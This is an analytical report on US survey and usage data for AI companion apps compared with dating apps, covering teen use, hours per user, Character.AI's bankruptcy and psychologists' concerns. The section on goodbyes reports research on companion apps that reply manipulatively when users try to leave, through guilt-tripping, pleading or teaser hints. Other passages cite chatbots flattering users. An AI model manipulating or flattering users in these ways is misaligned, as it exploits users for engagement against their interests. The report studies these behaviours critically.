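| Used Character.AI | 8% | 2% | 3% |

After this conversion, the Elon and Pew results are close, even though the surveys used different panels and wording. This makes both more credible and leaves little reason to quote the 27 per cent as a measure of companionship.

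In the Elon survey, the share of respondents who described AI as a friend also depended on the wording of the question. When they had to choose one of three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 45 per cent chose "just a tool", 38 per cent chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17 per cent chose something like a friend or confidant. When asked later whether they considered AI a friend, 31 per cent said yes.

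Estimates of romantic use vary the most. *Virtual Valentines?*, a press release about a Wheatley Institute survey of 2,969 adults, reports that nearly one in five had chatted with an AI romantic partner. That is about eight times the Elon figure for romantic chat. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a separate Wheatley survey of 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 in committed relationships, in which one in seven chatted with an AI romantic companion.

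Part of the gap arises because Elon asked only about the past six months. Wheatley also recruited extra young adults, so its overall figure depends on how it weighted them. Careless answers can also inflate any figure for rare behaviour. If 5 in 100 respondents click yes or no at random, a true figure of 3 per cent will appear as more than 5 per cent. These factors don't easily explain an eightfold difference, so the Wheatley figures are best treated as high outliers.

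### Teenagers

Surveys of teenagers disagree even more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues at Pew surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 from 25 September to 9 October 2025. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), they report that 16 per cent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions and 52 per cent used them at least a few times a month.

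Common Sense Media told its 1,060 respondents that companions excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions, but could include ChatGPT or Claude if they used them "as a companion". It left teenagers to decide what that meant. In Pew's survey, 47 per cent had used chatbots for fun. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT to play a character for fun could reasonably have told Common Sense Media that they had used a companion and told Pew that they had never sought emotional support.

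Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among those who used AI, 37 per cent (about 32 per cent of all the children surveyed) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 13 per cent did so every week. Of all the children, 56 per cent said they would go first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32 per cent to a friend and 5 per cent to a chatbot.

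A survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, produced a higher figure. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This group is broad because using a chatbot when overwhelmed can include asking for practical help. One 17-year-old told NPR that when she is overwhelmed, she has a chatbot help her put her tasks in order.

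| Survey | Ages | What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| JED Foundation, reported by NPR | 9–17 | Used chatbots for schoolwork and for company or in distress | nearly two-thirds |
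| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 13–17 | Used an AI companion, including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |

Some of the rise from 12 to 32 per cent could be real growth over the winter. But the Common Sense Media sample includes younger children, who use AI less, and "personal problems" covers more than "emotional support".

The newest survey counts companions and other chatbots together. In *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reports that use rises from 36 per cent of 9-year-olds to 73 per cent of 13-year-olds. Few young people seem attached to AI. Only 11 per cent of teenage users enjoy it "a lot", and 4 per cent of children chose ChatGPT when asked to name the one platform they couldn't live without.

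### Why people use companions, and what they think it does to them

The best-known figures on motives come from Match Group, a dating-app company with a stake in the results. It surveyed about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39 between 13 April and 8 May 2026. *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* (2026) reports that 12 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 had tried a companion app in the previous three months. This is evidently the source of the 12 per cent that DatingNews credited to Sensor Tower. The figure covers only single people and includes anyone who opened an app once.

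Of those who had tried an AI companion, 45 per cent gave boredom and entertainment as a reason, 43 per cent role-play, 38 per cent building a genuine connection and 26 per cent processing emotions. Match Group's conclusion that the motivation is "rarely connection" doesn't fit the 38 per cent who gave that reason. Too few people answered to support a firm conclusion either. If a third of the sample was aged 18 to 24, about 40 people answered this question, and only about three more of them chose entertainment than connection. Match Group also has an interest in presenting companions as a novelty and AI features in dating apps as welcome.

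The Elon survey has a larger sample but covers people who mostly use general-purpose assistants. Only 1 per cent of them used Character.AI more than any other chatbot, while 54 per cent used ChatGPT most. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, nearly twice the share who selected companionship when lonely from the list of purposes. Some people apparently chat with AI to feel less alone but wouldn't describe that as using it for companionship.

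The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 77 per cent of these users at least sometimes feel better after using AI, while 16 per cent at least sometimes feel worse. Seven per cent said AI sometimes makes them feel lonely, 6 per cent said it sometimes discourages them from talking to other people, and 35 per cent said it agrees with them too much. Fifty-nine per cent preferred a conversation with friends or family, 11 per cent preferred one with AI, and 27 per cent valued both about equally. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 per cent said they would miss it a lot and 36 per cent said they wouldn't miss it at all.

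Pew asked a wider group how using chatbots affects their relationships. Six per cent of adults said it helps, 7 per cent that it hurts and 35 per cent that it does neither. Most of the rest don't use chatbots. Among users, about one in eight report a benefit, one in seven report harm and seven in ten report no effect. Most users use chatbots for work or for looking things up, so the lack of a reported effect is unsurprising. These answers are weak evidence about the few who use chatbots for companionship.

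People can judge reasonably well whether a conversation with a chatbot cheered them up, but it is much harder for them to judge whether they would otherwise have called a friend that evening.

Americans are more worried about other people's use of chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from 22 to 28 June 2026 that asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with three problems.

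| Using chatbots for support with | Hurt more | Help more | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 29% | 22% | 18% | 31% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support and also the most likely to think chatbots do lonely people more harm than good. In that age group, 49 per cent expect more harm and 23 per cent expect more help. They may have seen more of this harm among their friends, or more news coverage of it. People over 65 are mainly unsure. Asian adults are more likely to expect help than harm, by 37 per cent to 25 per cent, though Pew's Asian sample includes only English speakers.

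### Hours per user

If so few people use companion apps, each must spend a long time on them to produce 705 million hours in a quarter. Dividing Sensor Tower's totals by the number of users estimated from surveys gives a rough average.

For dating, the user count comes from the research firm SSRS, which surveyed 2,012 adults in January 2026. SSRS (2026) found that 6 per cent were currently using a dating site or app, or about 16 million people. For companions, the nearest equivalent is Pew's 3 per cent for Character.AI, or about 8 million. The first quarter has 90 days, so:

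dating: 280 million hours / 16 million users ≈ 17.5 hours each ≈ 12 minutes a day

companions: 705 million hours / 8 million users ≈ 88 hours each ≈ 59 minutes a day

The figure for companions is too high because the count of 8 million leaves out many people who may have contributed to the hours. It excludes everyone under 18. Pew's autumn 2025 survey found that 9 per cent of teenagers used Character.AI, according to the AI newsletter Ben's Bites. Including them would add about 2 million people, though Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats soon after the survey, so some teenagers may have left or moved to other apps by early 2026. The count also excludes adults who use PolyBuzz, Replika or one of the many smaller apps but not Character.AI. No survey shows how many of these adults there are.

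| Assumed companion app users | Number | Minutes per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use Character.AI | 8 million | 59 |
| The same, plus teenagers who use Character.AI | 10 million | 47 |
| Twice as many, to allow for other apps | 20 million | 24 |

The figure of 20 million users is a guess, but a separate measurement is consistent with it. Sensor Tower puts the time American visitors spend on Character.AI's website at 12.5 hours a month, or about 25 minutes a day. If app users spend about as long, about 19 million of them would account for the 705 million hours. The true average is probably between 20 and 50 minutes a day.

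The dating estimate of 12 minutes may be too high, because Sensor Tower's hours include social discovery apps, whose users SSRS didn't count. Or it may be too low, because some of the 6 per cent use only dating websites or Facebook Dating, which is part of the main Facebook app, and their time probably isn't in the dating total.

Even if companion apps had 20 million users, the average user would spend about twice as long on them each day as the average dating app user spends on dating apps. Companion apps might have somewhat more users than dating apps or only half as many, but in either case much of the difference in total hours comes from each person using them for longer.

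SSRS's surveys also offer a little support for the fall in time spent on dating apps. According to *The Public and Online Dating 2026* (SSRS, 2026), the share of people who had ever dated online and were still doing so fell from 19 per cent in February 2025 to 15 per cent in January 2026. Each survey included fewer than 800 people who had ever dated online, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Whether companionship is the main use of generative AI

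The Harvard Business Review ranking that La Nación cited, which put therapy and companionship first, does not measure how often people use AI for each purpose, so it does not contradict Pew's 4 and 10 per cent. Marc Zao-Sanders, who compiled it, gathered examples of AI use largely from online forums such as Reddit, sorted them into 100 categories and ranked these by how useful and far-reaching they seemed. Few people post about asking ChatGPT to shorten an email, however often they do it, but someone whom a chatbot has helped through a bereavement may well want to tell others.

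By contrast, analyses of actual chats with ChatGPT and Claude find that companionship is a small share of use. In the 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. They found that 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4 per cent were games and role-play. McCain and colleagues at Anthropic did a similar analysis of Claude that year and classed 2.9 per cent of conversations as having an emotional or personal purpose. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations.

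These percentages are lower than Pew's partly because they are shares of messages or conversations, while Pew's are shares of people. About half of US adults use chatbots, so the 10 per cent who use them for emotional support are about a fifth of all users. If those people send as many messages as everyone else, and one in ten of their messages is personal, those messages make up 2 per cent of the total (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02), close to OpenAI's 1.9 per cent. The two sources differ in country and year, so the match is only illustrative.

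The classifiers may also miss some emotional use. A request for help with a text message to an estranged brother could count as writing, even if the user mostly wanted reassurance. OpenAI left out users who gave their age as under 18. It also left out people who had opted out of sharing their chats for training, and they may be more likely than others to discuss private matters. Both companies have some interest in showing that people use their products mainly for practical tasks. Still, the errors would have to be very large for emotional use, measured at 2 or 3 per cent, to be the leading use.

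A bigger limitation is that the counts cover only ChatGPT and Claude, so neither study includes time spent on apps made for talking to an AI partner or fictional character. If 100 million Americans used ChatGPT for 215 minutes a month, the average Huang gives, they would spend about 1.1 billion hours on it in a quarter, compared with 705 million on companion apps. Companion apps would then account for about two-fifths of the combined hours, although some of that time goes to interactive fiction and the calculation leaves out Gemini and other assistants. Companionship could therefore take up a substantial share of the time Americans spend talking to AI, even though it is a minor use of ChatGPT and Claude.

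## Why companion apps hold more hours than dating apps

Sensor Tower's explanation is that people stop using a dating app once they find a partner on it, whereas an AI companion offers "an ongoing relationship that keeps users online longer", as quoted by DatingNews. People do leave dating apps for this reason. A January 2026 SSRS survey found that 37 per cent of US adults had ever used a dating site or app, and that half of those had been in a committed relationship with someone they met through one.

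But most people who give up on a dating app do so long before they could have found a partner. *Match made in data* (2026), a report by the app analytics company Adjust, gives worldwide figures for 2025. Only 26 per cent of new users were still using a dating app the day after they installed it, 12 per cent after a week and 6 per cent after 30 days. Sensor Tower's explanation also can't account for the fall in hours over the year. Couples have always left dating apps, so their leaving could explain a 15 per cent fall in one year only if the apps had suddenly become much better at matching people.

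### Fewer users stay, but they stay for longer

Sensor Tower also found that dating apps keep more of their new users early on than companion apps do. DatingNews, which reports this without giving the rates, suggests that this is because a new dating-app user can start swiping at once, while rapport with an AI character takes time to build. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) similarly describes companion apps as having very long sessions but losing a large share of their users over time.

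An app can lose most of its new users and still accumulate more hours than another if those who remain use it heavily. Suppose 1,000 people install a dating app and another 1,000 install a companion app. After a month, 60 of the first group are still active, as Adjust's figures imply, and they each spend 12 minutes a day on the app, or 12 hours in total. If only 40 of the second group are still active but each spends 45 minutes a day, their total is 30 hours. The companion app has a third fewer active users but two and a half times the hours, about the ratio Sensor Tower reported.

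Character.AI's bankruptcy papers give an even higher figure for daily use. In a sworn declaration that Rijo describes, the chief executive said the app had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, who averaged about 120 minutes a day. If all of them used it that long every day, they would spend about 2.2 billion hours a quarter on it, three times Sensor Tower's American total for all companion apps combined. The average therefore probably covers only the days when people open the app. Even so, two days of average use add up to more time than the average ChatGPT user spends on ChatGPT in a month.

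Qian and colleagues found that sessions on companion platforms worldwide last 3.5 minutes on average. At that length, an American visitor to Character.AI's website would need about seven sessions every day to reach the 12.5 hours a month that Sensor Tower reports. More likely, many people leave companion sites almost immediately, while a smaller number stay for an hour.

### Design features that prolong use

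A conversation on a dating app depends on another person, who may be asleep, busy or no longer interested. A companion replies within seconds at any hour, so the user decides how long the conversation lasts. Companion conversations also have no natural end, and a user bored with one role-play can start another with the same character or a new one.

Memory gives people a reason to come back to the same companion. It also makes switching apps harder, because a new companion has no information about the user. Common Sense Media objects to long-term memory in the companion app Nomi, arguing that it creates the illusion of a relationship that deepens over time.

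Developers use notifications and other features to bring people back between conversations. In Deconstructor of Fun's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, a developer explains that the characters in the companion game Bside post updates about their day whether or not the player is there. Players check the app to see what their character has posted. Each post costs the developer a fraction of what a conversation costs and stays visible all day. The game also has branching stories, some written by players.

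The developer's main evidence that this works is Finch, a wellness app in which users look after a virtual pet. Finch keeps an estimated 54 per cent of new users after one day and 37 per cent after a week, far more than the average dating app. But Finch isn't an AI companion, and people who choose a wellness app may be unusually committed to using it every day, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Finch's retention comes from the pet.

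### What companions reply when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied a more direct way of prolonging use. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, using conversation records from three sources. Users said goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those from the other two sources. The rate was above half among some of the longest conversations.

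The researchers then tested six apps by having a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
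| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31 per cent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which makes more sense after four messages than after an hour. The audit can't show whether the companies intended these replies. Some user-created characters may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way, and language models learn from a lot of fiction in which people beg each other to stay.

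De Freitas and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,161 American adults to test whether the replies work. Each participant talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and the participant could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

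| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

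The hint had the largest effect. It is the basis for the paper's claim that manipulative replies increase engagement up to fourteenfold, as measured by the number of messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold. Participants stayed out of curiosity and did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than those who received a neutral reply. The more forceful replies worked partly by annoying people into answering back. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

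In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Unlike pleading or grabbing the user's arm, it also did not make people more inclined to quit the app. A company that wanted to keep people talking would therefore have good reason to use the hint and little reason to fear a backlash, at least according to people imagining the situation.

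These effects are large relative to a neutral goodbye but add very little to total hours. Weighted by how often each tactic appeared in the audit, the manipulative replies kept people for about 40 extra seconds. If users say goodbye in 23 per cent of conversations and 37 per cent of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, the average gain is between three and four seconds per conversation:

0.23 × 0.37 × 40 seconds ≈ 3.4 seconds

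Manipulative replies would add about 24 seconds even if half of all conversations ended with a goodbye, 59 per cent of the replies to those goodbyes were manipulative, and every manipulative reply used the most effective tactic. People who use companion apps for 20 to 50 minutes a day must be staying mostly for other reasons. The experiments did not test whether manipulative replies bring people back more often the next day, which could matter more.

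### Whether the hours came from dating apps

In the quarterly totals, dating and social discovery apps had a net loss of 50 million hours, which could account for only about 40 per cent of the 125 million hours that companion apps gained. Companion apps could still have caused the entire fall in dating hours, because their gain was larger than that loss.

Survey figures suggest that AI companions caused only part of the fall in dating-app hours. At the 17.5 hours per user estimated earlier, the 330 million hours in early 2025 would represent about 19 million dating-app users. Pew found that 7 per cent of all adults under 30 used a chatbot for companionship. If the same share of dating-app users did, that would be about 1.3 million people. Even if all of them had started that year and given up dating apps completely, the loss would be about 23 million hours, less than half of the actual fall.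 About 15 per cent of dating-app users would have had to switch to account for all of it.

Active daters might use companion apps more than other people do, because most are single and some are lonely, or they might use them less, because they are already busy talking to people. Match Group reported in *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* that 12 per cent of singles aged 18 to 24 in its 2026 survey had tried a companion app in the previous three months. That hints at above-average use among singles, but the figure includes people who tried an app only once, and many singles aren't dating. Match's annual *Singles in America* survey also includes singles who aren't looking for a partner.

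The Match Group survey gives better evidence on how singles combine AI with dating. According to Axios, 74 per cent of the singles surveyed use ChatGPT, and roughly 64 per cent say AI helps them write a stronger profile or start and continue conversations on dating apps. AI may reduce the time these people spend on dating apps by making messages quicker to write. Active daters also have a reason to avoid companion apps, or to keep quiet about using them, because two in five singles would refuse to date someone who uses one.

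Much of the time on companion apps could not have gone to dating apps, because most dating apps don't allow teenagers under 18 and some adult companion users already have a partner. The extra companion hours also didn't have to come from any other app. 125 million hours spread across about 300 million American smartphone users is 25 minutes each per quarter. Sensor Tower found that average phone use across 80 countries rose by 1.1 per cent in 2025, or about three and a half hours a quarter. If American use rose by close to that, the increase would be several times the growth in companion app use, though the time must still have come from something people do off their phones.

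The timing within the year fits displacement a little better. Dating and social discovery hours fell by more than 30 million between the first and third quarters of 2025, when companion use was growing quickly, and by less than 20 million over the next two quarters, when companion use was flat. This is weak evidence because there are only three data points and the changes could be partly seasonal.

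### Why people spend less time on dating apps

Dating apps were already losing users well before 2025. Match Group's chief executive said that daily users in the second quarter of 2026 were down 4 per cent on a year earlier, the smallest decline in ten quarters, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). Its daily users had therefore been falling faster since at least the start of 2024. Companion apps became much more popular over that period, with worldwide time on them growing by 68 per cent in 2025 alone, according to Sensor Tower. Match Group's user losses shrank as companion apps spread, which suggests that companions were not the main cause of dating apps' decline.

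Adjust also found that worldwide installs and sessions on dating apps fell in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, the number of sessions fell by 7 per cent and the average session shortened from 13.2 to 11.5 minutes. Together, these changes imply a fall of about 19 per cent in total time:

0.93 × (11.49 / 13.21) ≈ 0.81

This is close to the 15 per cent decline that Sensor Tower found in the United States, which makes the American figure more believable, although the two companies cover different apps and countries. About two-thirds of the fall came from shorter sessions. The share of new users who stayed after 30 days rose from 5 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent. People seem to be tiring of long swiping sessions more than they are quitting dating apps soon after joining.

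That pattern fits the usual explanation, dating-app fatigue. A researcher writing for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes a "boredom cycle", in which bored people open a dating app, have dull conversations and make the app more boring for everyone else. Boredom is also one of the most common reasons people give for trying an AI companion. Companion apps may therefore compete with dating apps, short videos and games for idle time, even among people who aren't looking for a substitute partner.

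Cost probably matters as well. Dating apps charge for greater visibility and better access to matches, and the RTÉ article argues that this makes it harder for many users to find the matches they want. Adjust reports that the apps' advertising cost per new install also rose, from $1.46 in 2024 to $2.76 in 2025. This increase would reduce the number of new users even if people liked the apps as much as before.

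Safety concerns keep some people off dating apps. SSRS found that 43 per cent of adults, and 55 per cent of women, think it is not safe to meet someone from a dating app in person. Among people who have never used one, 53 per cent think so, compared with 27 per cent of former users and 15 per cent of current users. This suggests that fear stops people from joining more often than it makes them leave. Fear would explain the recent decline only if it had grown, and a single survey can't show that.

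If young people are dating less, that would also reduce use of the apps, but such changes usually take many years and are unlikely to cause a 15 per cent fall in a single year. Some young people may instead prefer to meet in person. Tinder has started running events in several cities, and Match Group reports that 71 per cent of eligible users aged 18 to 24 in Los Angeles engaged with the events feature.

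Some of the fall may be unrelated to dating. Azar, a video-chat app that Match Group owns and Sensor Tower counts as social discovery, was temporarily missing from an app store and returned with a new design. StockStory reports that its absence reduced Match Group's revenue. If the removal happened before the end of March 2026, it would also have reduced the combined hours for dating and social discovery.

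### Whether Character.AI's age ban stopped the growth

Companion hours stopped growing at about the time Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a ban it announced in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company first limited minors to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks before ending access by 25 November. Sensor Tower's figures were 715 million hours for the third quarter of 2025, before the ban, and 705 million for the first quarter of 2026, after it, so continued growth among adults could have made up for a loss of teenage users.

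How much growth the ban could have hidden depends on the share of companion hours that disappeared with those users.

| Assumed share of all companion hours lost through the ban | Hours lost (million) | Implied growth in the remaining hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1% |
| 5% | 36 | 4% |
| 10% | 72 | 10% |
| 20% | 143 | 23% |

Companion hours had grown by 23 per cent in the previous two quarters. For that pace to have continued, the ban would have had to eliminate a fifth of all American companion hours. The available evidence suggests a smaller loss. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which state attorneys general said users had created 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, including 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. If minors accounted for the same share of Character.AI's hours, about 10 per cent, and Character.AI accounted for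 half of all companion hours, the ban would have removed about 5 per cent of the total.

The attorneys general argue that the company misclassified many minors as adults, so the true share of minors was probably higher than 10 per cent. But the ban applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors. The attorneys general also say teenagers could get round the ban and that it did not cover a feature called Stories. Teenagers who moved to another companion app would still count in Sensor Tower's total, if it includes minors at all. Dataconomy (2025) also reports that use by under-18s had already declined noticeably before the ban. The ban therefore probably explains only some of the slowdown.

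Character.AI made other changes that could have put adults off. It introduced ads in mid-2025 and, to save money, began adapting openly available models instead of developing its own.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Several families had sued the company after teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves, and it had settled multiple lawsuits earlier that year. However, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's filings show the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

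In the first eight months of 2026, computing still cost Character.AI about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. With 12 million users, the company spent about 58 cents a month on computing for each one and earned at most 44 cents. Americans spend more time on companion apps than on dating apps, but companion apps earn much less from that time. Match Group took in $853 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about $284 million a month, more than fifty times Character.AI's best month.

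Character.ai would have closed its platform if nobody had offered to keep it running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million for the app, its brand and its AI models. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of that month.

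Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is backing the bidder and that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale over concerns about children's data. Character.AI says that adults' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, but that under-18s' accounts and data will not. The attorneys general also warned that a buyer could reverse the voluntary ban on teenage chats. The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards.

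### Data that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether companions replace dating apps by tracking the same people's use of both, which national totals don't show. They could compare dating-app users who start using a companion with similar users who don't. For example, both groups might start at 12 minutes a day on dating apps, and after three months the companion users might spend 7 minutes and the others 10. The estimated displacement would then be 3 minutes a day, because the companion users would probably have cut 2 of the 5 lost minutes anyway.

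This comparison could still mislead if people turn to a companion because they have already decided to stop dating. An unexpected outage would reduce this problem because it cuts off all users at once, whatever their reasons for using the app. If time on dating apps rises among companion users during an outage, but not among other people, at least some of their companion time is replacing dating-app time. Character.AI's age ban also cut off users, but it can't be used to test this because it affected people too young for dating apps. Researchers could use it to check whether teenagers who lost access spent more time messaging their friends.

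Sensor Tower's panel should already record both kinds of app on the same phones, so the company could make these comparisons itself if enough panel members use both.

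## What psychologists warn of, and the cases behind the warnings

The specialists whom La Nación quoted alongside Sensor Tower's finding worry that an always agreeable partner may make people less patient with one another. They were not discussing dating apps. One of them, the psychiatrist Marian Rojas Estapé, had spoken to the newspaper about bonds with AI in general before the report came out. Her argument does not depend on whether Americans spend more time on companion apps than on dating apps.

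### The warnings as arguments

In the story carried by GDA, Rojas Estapé says the great risk is a growing preference for relationships without friction. An AI rarely contradicts its user, demands nothing, never gets tired and has no emotional wounds. She fears that people who get used to this will have less patience for waiting, disagreement and reconciliation. Someone who always retreats to it may lose some of their capacity to love a real person.

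This would happen only if patience with other people depends on practice, a companion provides none, and time with the companion replaces time with people. The last condition is the most doubtful. Someone who swaps half an hour of television for half an hour of Character.AI loses no practice, because watching television doesn't provide any either.

Rojas Estapé may also have in mind that an AI companion could change what people expect of others, so that a friend who is late or in a bad mood seems worse by comparison. This could happen even to users who see their friends as often as before, who should be fine if the problem is only lost practice. If expectations are the problem, these users should become less patient, for instance by giving up on a disagreement with a partner sooner than similar people who don't use a companion.

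AI companions also cause more friction than she suggests. De Freitas and colleagues found that several apps often responded to goodbyes by guilt-tripping users or pleading with them to stay. But learning to ignore these messages is unlikely to teach users how to resolve a conflict with another person.

The psychologist Bárbara Ayub argues that AI tends to tell users what they want to hear, which discourages critical thinking, and that its constant availability and ready answers lower people's tolerance of frustration and uncertainty. Her premise that AI tends to flatter users is well supported. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, also describes general-purpose chatbots as tending to flatter users and reinforce their views in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*, and adds that no single switch turns this off.

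If Ayub is right about flattery, people who discuss a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot should come away more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose chatbot raises the other person's side. If she is right about availability, people who can use a chatbot at any hour should cope worse with waiting than those limited to set times. Researchers can vary flattery and availability separately, so they could find that only one does harm.

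Ayub compares chatbots with conventional therapy, which has set times and pauses, so her argument applies best to people who use a chatbot as a therapist. Constant availability is harder to criticize in a companion, since people also value a friend who answers the phone at midnight.

An AI can now tailor bodies, ages and scenarios to a user's requests. Carolina Sánchez Agostini, a psychologist at Austral University in Argentina, is concerned about what happens when people get used to desire without limits or consequences. She asks how far this may distance them from real partners and how it could affect isolation, loneliness and depression.

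Her questions imply that made-to-order partners raise users' expectations, real partners then disappoint them, and users date less and become lonelier and more depressed. If this is right, a study that follows new users of romantic companions should find these changes in that order. If the loneliness comes before the romantic chat, it may be a cause of the chat rather than a result. Even if the argument is correct, it can explain little of the country's loneliness, because about 2 per cent of adult internet users in the Elon University survey had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months.

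### What the American Psychological Association advises

The American Psychological Association is the main professional body for US psychologists. Its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) groups Character.AI with ChatGPT as products that people use for company and mental health support despite little or no evidence behind them.

The APA traces dependence to the human habit of seeing minds in things that respond to us. Avatars, warm replies and flattery strengthen the habit, and many chatbots also keep people talking, much as endless scrolling keeps them on social media. The danger is greatest for users whose thinking is already distorted. A chatbot that agrees with them can worsen the distortion, and the agreement gives them a reason to come back.

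The APA wants developers to limit chatbots' memory, make them seem less human and prompt users to take breaks. Makers of companion apps sell memory and a human manner as features, so following this advice would weaken their products. Warning signs for users include hiding their use, preferring the chatbot to people and spending too much time with it.

The APA's advisory overstates how many teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. It gives 33 per cent of teenagers, but in the Common Sense Media survey, 33 per cent was the share among teenagers who used companions, which is about 24 per cent of all teenagers.

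The American Psychological Association surveyed psychologists about their patients in April 2026 and published the results in a June press release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68 per cent had noticed or heard that patients felt supported or validated, and 41 per cent reported that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36 per cent of psychologists reported that patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15 per cent reported that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions.

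These are shares of psychologists, and the shares of patients could be far lower. In the same week as Sensor Tower's report, Grados (2026), in *Las relaciones con inteligencia artificial crecen en Estados Unidos*, cited the finding that 13 per cent of psychologists had seen intimate relationships between patients and chatbots. Suppose that each psychologist sees 40 patients and that 1 patient in 300 has such a relationship. The share of psychologists with at least one such patient would be:

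1 − (299/300)^40 ≈ 0.125

So 13 per cent of psychologists could report a worrying case even if about a third of 1 per cent of patients were affected. Only 6.3 per cent of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with such a case to report may have been more likely to take part. The survey also misses chatbot users who don't see a psychologist.

The APA currently holds that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified professional, but it also publishes a guide to using chatbots carefully. The APA tells users to check medical information with a clinician, to ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and to keep their use from interfering with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life. By this advice, two hours a day could be harmless or too much, depending on what the time replaces.

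In the survey, 54 per cent of psychologists were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, and 93 per cent had concerns about certain patients doing so. These answers are consistent if psychologists think the risk depends mainly on the patient. The association represents people whose work chatbots might replace, so it has an interest in concluding that AI should only supplement a human therapist. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and the GAO, which has no such interest, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

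### The case for companions

Rojas Estapé compares an AI with a good human relationship, but many people who talk to an AI companion late at night have no such relationship to neglect. Without half an hour of undemanding conversation with an AI, a housebound widower may spend that time in silence. If nobody visits him, the conversation doesn't take away any practice at handling other people's moods.

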